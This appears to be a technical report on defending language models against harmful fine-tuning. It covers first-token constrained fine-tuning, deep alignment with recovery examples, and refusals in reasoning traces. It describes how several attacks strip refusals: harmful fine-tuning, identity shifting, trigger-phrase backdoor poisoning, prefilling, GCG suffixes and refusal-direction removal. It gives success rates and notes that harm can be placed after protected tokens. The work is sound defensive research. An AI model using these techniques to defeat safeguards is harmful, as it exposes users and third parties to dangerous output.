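# First-token safety constraints and reasoning models that decide late in a long trace

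## Background: refusals, fine-tuning and reasoning traces

First-token safety constraints defend language models against harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, whether or not anyone intends that result. Chat models usually refuse in the first few words of a response, so these defences keep those words close to what the original, safe model would have written. Reasoning models write a long passage of reasoning, called the trace, before they answer, and the choice between refusing and complying may form anywhere in it. No published experiment appears to have applied the original first-token constraint to a reasoning model and then attacked that model by fine-tuning. Whether the defence would hold must therefore be inferred from tests on chat models and separate measurements on reasoning models.

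### Tokens and refusals

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a next-token distribution: a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, the probability of the whole response is a product over its positions,

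$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\times\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\times\,\cdots\,\times\,\pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}),$$

where $n=|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it.

Each token depends on those before it, so an early token can strongly influence the rest of the response. After "I cannot", the model will most likely finish a refusal, while after "Sure, here is", it will most likely give instructions. It can still switch from one to the other, but this is unlikely because it learned its probabilities from ordinary text, which rarely makes such a switch.

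A base model, which has only been pretrained on such text, rarely refuses requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, typically in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce responses that score well by human preferences. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the base version of Google's Gemma-7B gave harmful output 85.4% of the time and the safety-trained version 2.1%.

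Models trained this way begin most refusals with the same few words. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the same instructions, and a safety-trained Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues argue that the training changed little beyond these openings, which they call shallow safety alignment.

Reasoning models learn to refuse in more varied ways. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can download, went through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies inside its trace. Other reasoning models come from distillation, in which a smaller model trains on a larger one's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained two of its small models on about 800,000 samples generated by its large model R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points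 out that DeepSeek documents a safety stage for R1 but none for these two small models. They probably picked up any refusals from R1's samples or from the models DeepSeek started with. Because reasoning models can have quite different safety training, a result on one may not carry over to another.

### How fine-tuning undoes refusals

Fine-tuning takes a finished model and trains it further on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to a company's task or style. In the supervised form, the dataset consists of prompts with the desired responses, and training minimises

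$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over the dataset. In words, training raises the probability of each token of the desired response, given the tokens before it. Nothing in this formula refers to safety. If the desired responses are harmful, the same procedure teaches harm.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own responses to a set of prompts, a reward function chosen by the customer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The customer does not need to supply desired responses.

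Several cloud companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers don't need their own hardware and often don't need access to the weights. They upload a file of examples, pick a base model and start the job. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for good results.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model gave harmful responses to 1.5% of test requests before training, 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Each update used at most 64 examples, so after six updates the model had seen each harmful pair fewer than four times on average. A provider cannot detect such an attack from the size of the job, because legitimate customers also run jobs this small.

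Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when the customer means no harm. Qi and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless datasets had this effect. One plausible reason is that every example response in a dataset of ordinary tasks complies immediately.

The defences discussed here change the training itself. They keep a frozen copy of the safety-trained model that fine-tuning starts from, called the reference model, and penalise the fine-tuned model for moving away from it. Constrained fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues proposed, applies most of that penalty to the first few response tokens.

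Such a defence is useful only where the defender controls the training objective, which depends on which providers offer fine-tuning and for which models. In late 2026 customers can fine-tune reasoning models at several providers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Microsoft offers fine-tuning of GPT-5 to approved customers (Microsoft, 2026), and Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and GPT-OSS. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, the platform has been closed to organisations new to fine-tuning since May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start jobs from 6 January 2027.

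These services differ in how much they leave to the customer. Google runs a fixed procedure on the customer's data or reward function, and could in principle add a safety penalty to it. Customers of Thinking Machines Lab write their own training loop and loss, and Microsoft put a similar option into public preview in November 2026 (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). These two providers would have to impose the penalty on code that the customer wrote. Someone who downloads open weights and trains them on private hardware can leave the penalty out. First-token constraints are therefore useful to providers, and to well-meaning customers who want to avoid damaging their own models, but they do not stop an attacker who has the weights.

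### Four measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful response. Researchers usually have another language model judge the responses (Qi and colleagues used GPT-4). The rate therefore depends on the judge and the test set as well as the model being tested, so rates from different papers are only loosely comparable.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. A defence that lowers attack success by raising over-refusal is therefore a smaller improvement than it seems.

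KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose that a response to some harmful request can start with just two tokens, "I" (on the way to "I cannot") and "Sure". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If mild fine-tuning moves these to 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference model is

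$$0.90 \ln \frac{0.90}{0.95} + 0.10 \ln \frac{0.10}{0.05} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

If an attack moves them to 0.10 and 0.90, it is

$$0.10 \ln \frac{0.10}{0.95} + 0.90 \ln \frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx 2.38 \text{ nats},$$

more than a hundred times as much. The order of the two distributions matters. With the reference model first, the attack comes out at 1.99 nats.

Researchers can measure this divergence at every position of a response. Both models are given the same prompt and preceding tokens, and the divergence compares their distributions for the next token. It therefore measures how differently the two models would continue a given text, but not how likely either model was to produce that text. This distinction hardly matters for a chat model's first few tokens, because almost no response text precedes them, but it matters a lot after a long trace.

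A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an outcome, such as whether a model will end up refusing, from the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers the model computes at each token. If a probe succeeds halfway through a trace, the activations at that point already contain information about the outcome. The model may not use that information, so a probe's success is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes something and observes how the model's behavior changes.

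### Two layouts, and two meanings of "first tokens"

A chat model's output follows the prompt directly:

prompt → answer

A reasoning model puts two more parts in between:

prompt → trace → end-of-thinking marker → final answer

The model generates the trace one token at a time, as it does the answer. An end-of-thinking marker, which is a fixed token or short string of tokens, then closes the trace and starts the final answer. Many models put "think" tags around the trace, while GPT-OSS labels it as analysis. Applications often hide the trace from the user or show a summary of it. The model processes the trace like any other preceding text, and every token of the answer depends on it.

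When asked how to break into a house, Llama-2-7B-Chat answers "I cannot fulfill your request", and its first token is already part of the refusal. A reasoning model might first generate a trace that identifies the request as being about burglary, raises the possibility that the person is locked out of their own home, and cites a rule about illegal activity. It might then close the trace and write "I'm sorry", but the reasoning could equally lead it to help.

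Yamaguchi and colleagues write that a chat model has to choose whether to refuse at the boundary between prompt and response, while a reasoning model could choose on entering the trace, at any point within it, or on passing from the trace to the answer. The claim about chat models fairly describes how safety-trained ones usually behave, but it is slightly too strong, since a chat model can break off a harmful answer it has begun, and developers can train it to do so.

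In a reasoning model, "first tokens" can mean either the trace opening (the first tokens or first sentence of the trace) or the answer opening (the first tokens after the end-of-thinking marker). In a chat model the two are the same, so a method designed for chat models doesn't need to distinguish them. Code that counts positions from the first generated token would, if left unchanged, protect the trace opening, while code that looks only at the final answer would protect the answer opening.

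The training data can blur this further, because many fine-tuning datasets contain prompts and answers but no traces. In its guidance on supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, Google Cloud says that the model learns from such data to omit the thinking process, and suggests turning thinking off or to its lowest setting for tuned tasks. A reasoning model tuned and run this way behaves much like a chat model on those tasks, and the opening of its output is again the opening of its answer. The hard case is therefore a fine-tuned model that still reasons at length.

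In that case, the constraint could fail in either position. If it covers the opening of the trace, the fine-tuned model could begin its trace as the reference model would, then drift towards compliance some hundreds of tokens later, where no constraint applies. A constraint on the opening of the answer requires only that the fine-tuned model start its answer as the reference model would after the same trace. If fine-tuning has produced a trace that argues for helping, the reference model might start with "Sure" too, and the penalty would be close to zero.

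Whether either failure happens in practice depends on the refusal decision. This report's working definition of that decision is the point in generation after which resampling the rest of the output rarely changes whether the model refuses. To find it, a researcher cuts the output at some position, generates the rest many times, and counts how often the model refuses. A constraint on the opening of the trace or the answer helps only if the refusal decision falls within the protected tokens or if those tokens reliably determine the later decision.

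## How constraining the first five tokens works

Constrained fine-tuning relies on the shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues reported in 2024. Their evidence comes from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and they tested the defence on chat versions of the same models, which produce no reasoning trace.

### Evidence that refusals depend on their opening words

Qi and colleagues tested whether the stock phrases that open nearly all of the two chat models' refusals affect what follows or are just a habit of wording. They used the base models and wrote the first words of each response for them. Without a set opening, the Llama base model gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 16.4% when its response had to begin with "I cannot", 5.4% with "I cannot fulfill", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the last phrase, the Gemma base model's rate was 1.0%, lower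 than that of the safety-trained Gemma model responding freely.

Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all of its measured effect by making a few opening phrases likely and leaving everything else alone.

Qi and colleagues measured where the safety-trained and base models differ. They paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (one that no longer refused), then computed the KL divergence between the two models at each token of these answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once given the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

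Standard safety training does nothing to extend the effect to later tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and nobody naturally starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. In preference training, the model learns from scores on its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on what it would write after one.

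When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) has size $1-p$, so the update is weaker the more the model expects the token. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that this also makes refusals shallow, since even a base model expects the rest of a refusal once it has read "I cannot". They gave two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ready-made refusals of 256 harmful instructions. The probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. Their theorem assumes probabilities close to 1, where training on later tokens would barely change the model. At 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum, so the measurements support only the milder claim that later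 refusal tokens contribute less to training than the first ones do.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different explanation. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the weights that process them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. But this would be true of training on any text, so it doesn't explain why refusals in particular should be shallow.

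### What fine-tuning changes first

If a refusal depends on a few tokens, an attacker has little to change. Qi and colleagues measured the loss and gradients at each token position during the six-update attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat described earlier. The loss on the harmful training answers was much higher at the first few tokens, because the model was likely to begin with a refusal and gave the harmful openings very low probabilities. The gradients at those positions were correspondingly large. The researchers then had the fine-tuned model answer harmful test instructions and measured how far it diverged from the reference model at each token of its responses. After only a few updates, its distributions over the first tokens had moved far more than those over later ones.

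Harmless training data produces a similar imbalance. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to begin helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in a task dataset usually start with the answer. This mismatch causes large gradients at the first tokens. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also disrupt the model's refusal openings, which occupy the same positions.

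The timing fits their suggestion, since nearly all the damage happened while the gradients at the first tokens were largest. On SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries, attack success reached 22.1% after 10 updates and 25.5% after a full run of more than 600. On SQL Create Context, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, it was 13.6% after 10 updates and 14.9% at the end.

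### The training objective

Constrained fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the training responses as ordinary fine-tuning does, but reduces the push on a token once its probability has risen well above the reference model's. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right].$$

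Here $D$ is the fine-tuning dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over its prompts $x$ and responses $y$. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and the frozen reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta_t$, chosen by whoever runs the training, sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$.

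The effect of $\beta_t$ is easier to see in the gradient. Write

$$\Delta_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

for the reference model's log-probability minus the fine-tuned model's. Since $-\log\sigma(-z)=\log(1+e^{z})$, the loss at position $t$ is

$$\ell_t=\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\left(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\right).$$

The derivative of $\log(1+e^z)$ is $\sigma(z)$, so the chain rule gives $\nabla\ell_t=2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)\,\nabla\Delta_t$. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to $\nabla\Delta_t$, which leaves

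$$\nabla\ell_t=-w_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad w_t=2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t).$$

This is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning multiplied by a weight $w_t$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta_t=0$ and $w_t=1$ for any $\beta_t$. Qi and colleagues put the factor $2/\beta_t$ in the loss to get this result. As training raises the token's probability, $\Delta_t$ becomes negative and the weight shrinks.

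Suppose that training has raised a token's log-probability by 2 nats, so that $\Delta_t=-2$. Its probability is now about 7.4 times what it was. If the token is "Sure" and the reference model gives it 0.05, the fine-tuned model gives it 0.37. The weight on any further push is then

- $2\sigma(-4)\approx0.04$ with $\beta_t=2$,
- $2\sigma(-1)\approx0.54$ with $\beta_t=0.5$,
- $2\sigma(-0.2)\approx0.90$ with $\beta_t=0.1$.

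With $\beta_t=2$, training on this token has almost stopped, while with $\beta_t=0.1$ it continues nearly as before. If other updates have pushed the token's probability below the reference model's, the weight rises above 1, towards a maximum of 2, and training raises the probability again.

The weight depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the constraint is strongest against tokens to which the reference model assigns a very low probability. If the reference model gives a harmful opening a probability of one in 100,000, a rise of 2 nats brings it to only about seven in 100,000, and at $\beta_t=2$ the weight has already fallen to 0.04. But if the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.5, training can raise it to 1 without the weight dropping below 0.4. The constraint is therefore weak where the reference model was already fairly likely to comply.

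Qi and colleagues also derive this loss from reinforcement learning. They start from an objective that rewards the model for each token and subtracts $\beta_t$ for every nat of KL divergence from the reference model at position $t$. They then treat each token in the customer's data as better than what the reference model would have written, and simplify the result to a bound that needs no explicit reward. $\beta_t$ can therefore be read as the strength of the penalty on divergence at position $t$, although the final loss involves only the probability of the dataset's token at each position, not the KL divergence itself.

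Qi and colleagues prove that, for very large $\beta_t$, the loss reaches its minimum only when the fine-tuned model's distribution matches the reference model's exactly. The proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary could occur at position $t$ in the data, which is far from true of 100 harmful examples. In practice, the loss preserves refusals by limiting how much more likely the harmful openings in the dataset can become, without directly rewarding refusal words.

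The constraint adds little computation. The trainer runs the reference model over the dataset once, stores one probability per token, and reuses them throughout training. In Qi and colleagues' runs on harmless tasks, training took 5% to 7% longer.

### The published setting

Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 for everything after. Fine-tuning can change the model's predictions only a little for tokens two to five and considerably more for the first token, while training on the rest of the response is almost normal. A customer can still fine-tune the model for a task, since most of what a task requires comes after the fifth token.

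They also added a warm-up, in which the learning rate (the size of each update) rises steadily over the first 10 updates. The warm-up is necessary because every weight starts at 1, so constrained training is identical to ordinary training until the fine-tuned model moves away from the reference model. Six ordinary updates can be enough to remove most refusals. Smaller early updates let the weights start to fall before the model has moved far from the reference model.

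### Results on attacks and harmless tasks

The tests covered three attacks. The harmful-examples attack, described earlier, uses 100 harmful requests and answers. Identity shifting uses 100 examples that teach the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to begin every answer by agreeing. Backdoor poisoning combines 100 harmful requests that receive refusals with 100 that contain a secret trigger phrase and receive harmful answers, so the model looks safe until someone uses the trigger. The harmless tasks were SAMSum, SQL Create Context and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

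The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, including runs that separate the constraint from the warm-up. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only those with the worst score counted as harmful.

| Training data | Before training | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Constrained, no warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
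| Identity shifting | 0 | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| SAMSum | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The full method cuts the success rate of the harmful-examples attack from 88.9% to 4.6%, while warm-up alone has no effect on it. Defending against identity shifting takes both warm-up and the constraint, because with either one alone the model still complies with more than 40% of harmful requests. The constraint alone is enough to defend against the backdoor. Results are similar for the safety-trained Gemma model, where the success rate falls from 81.6% to 1.9% for the harmful-examples attack, from 83.6% to 9.1% for identity shifting, and from 82.3% to 1.9% for the triggered backdoor.

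On the harmless tasks, however, a customer could get most of the safety benefit from warm-up alone, without a reference model. Qi and colleagues' main comparison doesn't separate the effect of warm-up from that of the constraint, because it sets constrained training with warm-up against ordinary training without it. On SAMSum, warm-up alone lowers attack success to 3.8%, while the constraint alone leaves it at 23.1%. On SQL Create Context, either measure is enough. These results also support the idea that oversized early updates cause the damage on harmless data. Gemma hardly needed protection here, since ordinary training on the three tasks left attack success against it below 3%.

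Customers would lose some task performance under the constraint, though usually not much. Llama's score on SAMSum, which measures word overlap with a human summary, was 51.7 after ordinary training and 50.1 after constrained training. On SQL Create Context, the scores were 99.1 and 98.5. The loss was larger on GSM8K, where Llama's accuracy was 25.5% before training, 41.7% after ordinary training and 37.4% after constrained training, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement. Gemma's scores after constrained training were within 0.6 points of its scores after ordinary training on all three tasks.

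All three attacks date from 2023, before the defence existed, so nobody designed them to get around it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks might do so.

### How much the position matters

Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with the same $\beta$ at every position to check that the benefit comes from protecting the opening tokens. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates, and the last two measure task performance.

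| Value of β | Harmful examples | Identity shifting | Backdoor, with trigger | SAMSum score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 86.2 | 41.6 | 74.4 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
| 0.5 throughout | 7.2 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 throughout | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 42.5 | 2.1 |
| Published setting | 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 50.1 | 37.4 |

A uniform constraint of 0.1 barely slows the harmful-examples attack. The published setting uses the same value from the sixth token on, so its protection must come almost entirely from the first five tokens. A uniform constraint of 2 gives the best safety but reduces mathematics accuracy to 2.1%, far below the model's accuracy before any training.

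The comparison with a uniform 0.5 across the whole response is the most informative, because both settings constrain the first token equally. The published setting is stricter on tokens two to five and looser on everything after. With it, Llama resists all three attacks better and scores higher on GSM8K.

None of these runs moved the strict constraint to later positions or changed the number of tokens it covers. They show that protecting the opening is efficient in this model, but they don't establish that five is the right number of tokens or where the strict constraint should go in a model that refuses at a different point.

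### Re-tests by other groups

An, Yang and colleagues (2026) used constrained fine-tuning as a baseline for their own defence in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*. They repeated the harmful-examples attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found 25.2% attack success without warm-up and 6.1% with it, close to the 29.1% and 4.6% that Qi and colleagues reported. They write that warm-up strengthens the attack, but attack success fell with warm-up in both sets of results.

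The defence also worked on newer chat models, though less completely. The same attack's success rate fell from 95.1% to 21.5% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which An and colleagues trained without warm-up, and from 91.5% to 10.1% on Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, which they trained with warm-up.

The constraint worked much less well against training on BeaverTails, a larger collection of harmful questions and answers. It lowered attack success from 62.5% to 37.8% on Llama, from 63.6% to 46.4% on Qwen, and from 64.5% to 47.7% on Gemma. Missing warm-up can't explain the Gemma result, and the amount of training is a more likely cause. The weight $w_t$ shrinks but never reaches zero, so a larger harmful dataset, with many more updates, can keep changing the openings until they are no longer safe. If that is right, a provider shouldn't expect the low figures from the 100-example attack to hold for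 a much larger one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LookAhead Tuning*, found that the constraint barely improved safety after fine-tuning on SAMSum, a harmless dataset. Llama-2-7B-Chat responded safely to 69.1% of harmful instructions after ordinary training and 69.7% after constrained training, compared with 99.4% before any fine-tuning. They also measured a larger drop in accuracy on GSM8K, from 42.9% after ordinary training to 35.6% after constrained training. They describe no warm-up in their training set-up, and their SAMSum result matches what Qi and colleagues got without one. An and colleagues, also without warm-up, found that constrained training lowered attack success for Llama on SAMSum only slightly, from 22.1% to 20.0%.

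Warm-up is therefore part of the defence, even though the objective doesn't include it. A provider that runs a fixed training procedure can require it. If customers write their own training loop, the provider would have to control the learning rate as well as the loss.

### What the method assumes

The constraint protects refusals only if the model decides to refuse within the first five tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat and the safety-trained Gemma model do so almost every time, because their refusals begin with phrases such as "I cannot". A model that opened with a neutral sentence about the request and refused in the next one would decide where $\beta$ is only 0.1. Fine-tuning could then change that decision almost freely, as the runs with $\beta = 0.1$ at every token suggest.

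The method also requires that keeping the protected tokens the same keeps the rest of the response safe. The experiment with base models supports this for ordinary refusals, since a refusal phrase alone made most continuations harmless. But those models had learned from ordinary text, where refusals rarely turn into help, and an attacker can write training data in which they do. For this reason, An and colleagues object that hand-set values of $\beta$ work only if the harmful content appears where the defender expected it. Attacks exploit this by placing the harm after the protected tokens.

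Finally, the reference model must favour refusing at the protected positions. This is a safe assumption for a chat model at the first token, because only the prompt comes before it and the reference model refuses nearly all harmful prompts. At tokens two to five, the comparison also depends on how the training response began. If it began with "Sure", the constraint keeps the fine-tuned model close to what the reference model would write after "Sure", which may well be an answer. The constraint becomes more likely to preserve compliance instead of refusal as the amount of compliant text before a protected token grows.

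## How training a model to recover from a harmful start works

Deep safety alignment is safety training that also teaches a model to return to refusal after its response has started harmfully. The developer applies it before anyone fine-tunes the model. If fine-tuning then changes the opening tokens, the rest of the response may still be safe. Constrained fine-tuning instead limits how much a later fine-tuning job can change those opening tokens. Qi and colleagues proposed both protections in the same paper and tested both on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

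### Why suppressing the first token is not enough

Let $h$ be a harmful response to a request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. The probability of the whole response is

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\,\times\,\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Safety training can make this product small by shrinking either factor. In an extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1. The model never gives this response on its own, but would complete the response with certainty if something else supplied the first token.

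A less extreme model might start with "Sure" in one of every thousand responses to harmful requests, and then give a harmful answer 90% of the time. Only 0.09% of its responses to these requests are harmful answers that start with "Sure", so it looks safe in ordinary testing. But an attacker who can make it start with "Sure" gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

The simplest way to do that is a prefilling attack, where the attacker writes the first tokens of the response and lets the model continue. Anyone running open weights can do this, and some commercial services have offered it as a feature. Harmful fine-tuning has a similar effect because it raises the first factor. To resist both, a model would need to keep $\pi_\theta(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\leq k})$ small for every $k$, so that it is unlikely to finish a harmful response no matter how much of it is already written.

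### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from a harmful start using "safety recovery examples". Each consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful response $h$, and a refusal $r$. In one example, the response to a request for bomb-making instructions starts listing materials and then switches, with no transition, to "I cannot fulfill your request". Ordinary safety training includes almost no text like this.

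The training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\leq k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

The first part raises the probability of the refusal after a harmful start. The harmful tokens are only context, so the model does not learn to write them. The number of harmful tokens, $k$, is 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The second part preserves the model's usefulness by training it on harmless instructions $x'$ with the answers $y'$ that it gave before this training.

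The safety set $D_H$ contained only 256 examples. Qi and colleagues took the refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat and the harmful responses from a jailbroken copy of it. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2, used 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in each update, and went through the safety set 10 times, for about 160 updates. Meta's safety-training data is not public, so they had to add this training to the finished chat model, which they consider worse than including it from the start.

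They then ran prefilling attacks on the original model and the deepened one. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| Deepened model | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the harmful starts in this test, so the deepened model had learned more than to recognise Llama's own harmful writing. But all four lengths tested were within the range it had trained on.

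The training also helped against attacks that don't supply any of the model's response. One of these, GCG, searches for a string of characters that an attacker can add to a request to make the model begin by agreeing. Its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the main set of harmful instructions. The model became only slightly less useful. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the training.

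### Training without the refusal direction

Recovery examples put harmful text in front of the model. DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed for chat models, also interferes with the model's activations during training. It relies on the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that is closely tied to refusing. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones, and keep the candidate that best controls refusal. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation vector $v$ gives

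$$v' = v - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} v.$$

During training, DeepRefusal randomly selects layers, then randomly selects tokens within each of those layers, and removes the direction at those tokens. With the preferred probability of 0.5 for each selection, this affects about a quarter of the layer and token combinations. The model must still produce a refusal, so it has to learn ways of refusing that don't depend on this direction being present everywhere.

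DeepRefusal trains a model on harmful starts of 20 to 25 tokens while randomly removing its refusal direction. On Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prefilling attacks succeeded 86.8% of the time before training, 3.0% after training with harmful starts alone, and 0.4% after the full method. The random removal made a much larger difference against attacks that remove the refusal direction from the running model, which succeeded 77.7% of the time after training with harmful starts alone and 0.2% after the full method.

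When training left out the harmful starts, however, prefilling attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time, nearly as often as on the untrained model. Practice at refusing with damaged activations did not teach the model to abandon a harmful response once it had begun. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results for a method aimed at jailbreak prompts, which kept the success rate of 5- to 25-token prefilling attacks at or below 5.5% on three of five models. It adds that some models may still need explicit training against prefilling.

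The more often DeepRefusal removes the direction, the more harmless requests the trained model refuses. It refused 20.0% of harmless test requests with no removal, 28.5% at a removal probability of 0.5, and 49.5% at a probability of 1.

### Recovery inside a reasoning trace

A reasoning model can begin a trace well and go wrong in the middle, which Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call a snowball effect in *AdvChain*. They had GPT-4o score each step of a trace from 1 (safe) to 5 (clearly harmful), and looked at traces that started safe but ended in a harmful answer. The average score began below 1.5 and often passed 4 by the last steps. Because they selected traces with this pattern, the result shows how the drift proceeds but not how common it is.

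AdvChain trains reasoning models on traces that contain a mistake and its correction. The researchers start with a trace in which a model refuses a harmful request. A second, stronger model inserts a passage that begins to justify helping, followed by one that identifies the mistake and returns to the refusal. The dataset has 800 of these examples and 200 in which the model is needlessly suspicious of a harmless request and then decides to help.

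Unlike Qi and colleagues' loss, AdvChain's covers the whole trace, including the passage that argues for helping. The model therefore learns to write such arguments as well as reject them. This doesn't seem to have hurt it in the published tests, but its safety depends on reliably correcting itself after making them.

Zhu and colleagues tested recovery by giving each model 150 traces that turn from refusal towards compliance and letting it continue them. AdvChain training reduced attack success from 74.7% to 9.3% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 30.0% to 8.7% on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Training the DeepSeek model on 1,000 traces from the STAR-1 dataset, which refuse without any mistake, left the rate at 54.7%. The comparison somewhat favours AdvChain because a stronger model made the test traces by inserting a harmful turn into a safe trace, much as in AdvChain's training data.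 AdvChain also caused little over-refusal. On one test, the DeepSeek model refused 18.0% of harmless requests after AdvChain training, compared with 16.8% before training and 42.0% after training on STAR-1.

Two other methods use reinforcement learning, so the model must learn for itself how to recover. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, RECAP, in which the model continues from the first 500 words of an unsafe trace that another model wrote. It earns a reward if its final answer is safe, and the updates apply only to the tokens it wrote. Some harmless requests come with overcautious traces, which the model must overrule to earn the reward.

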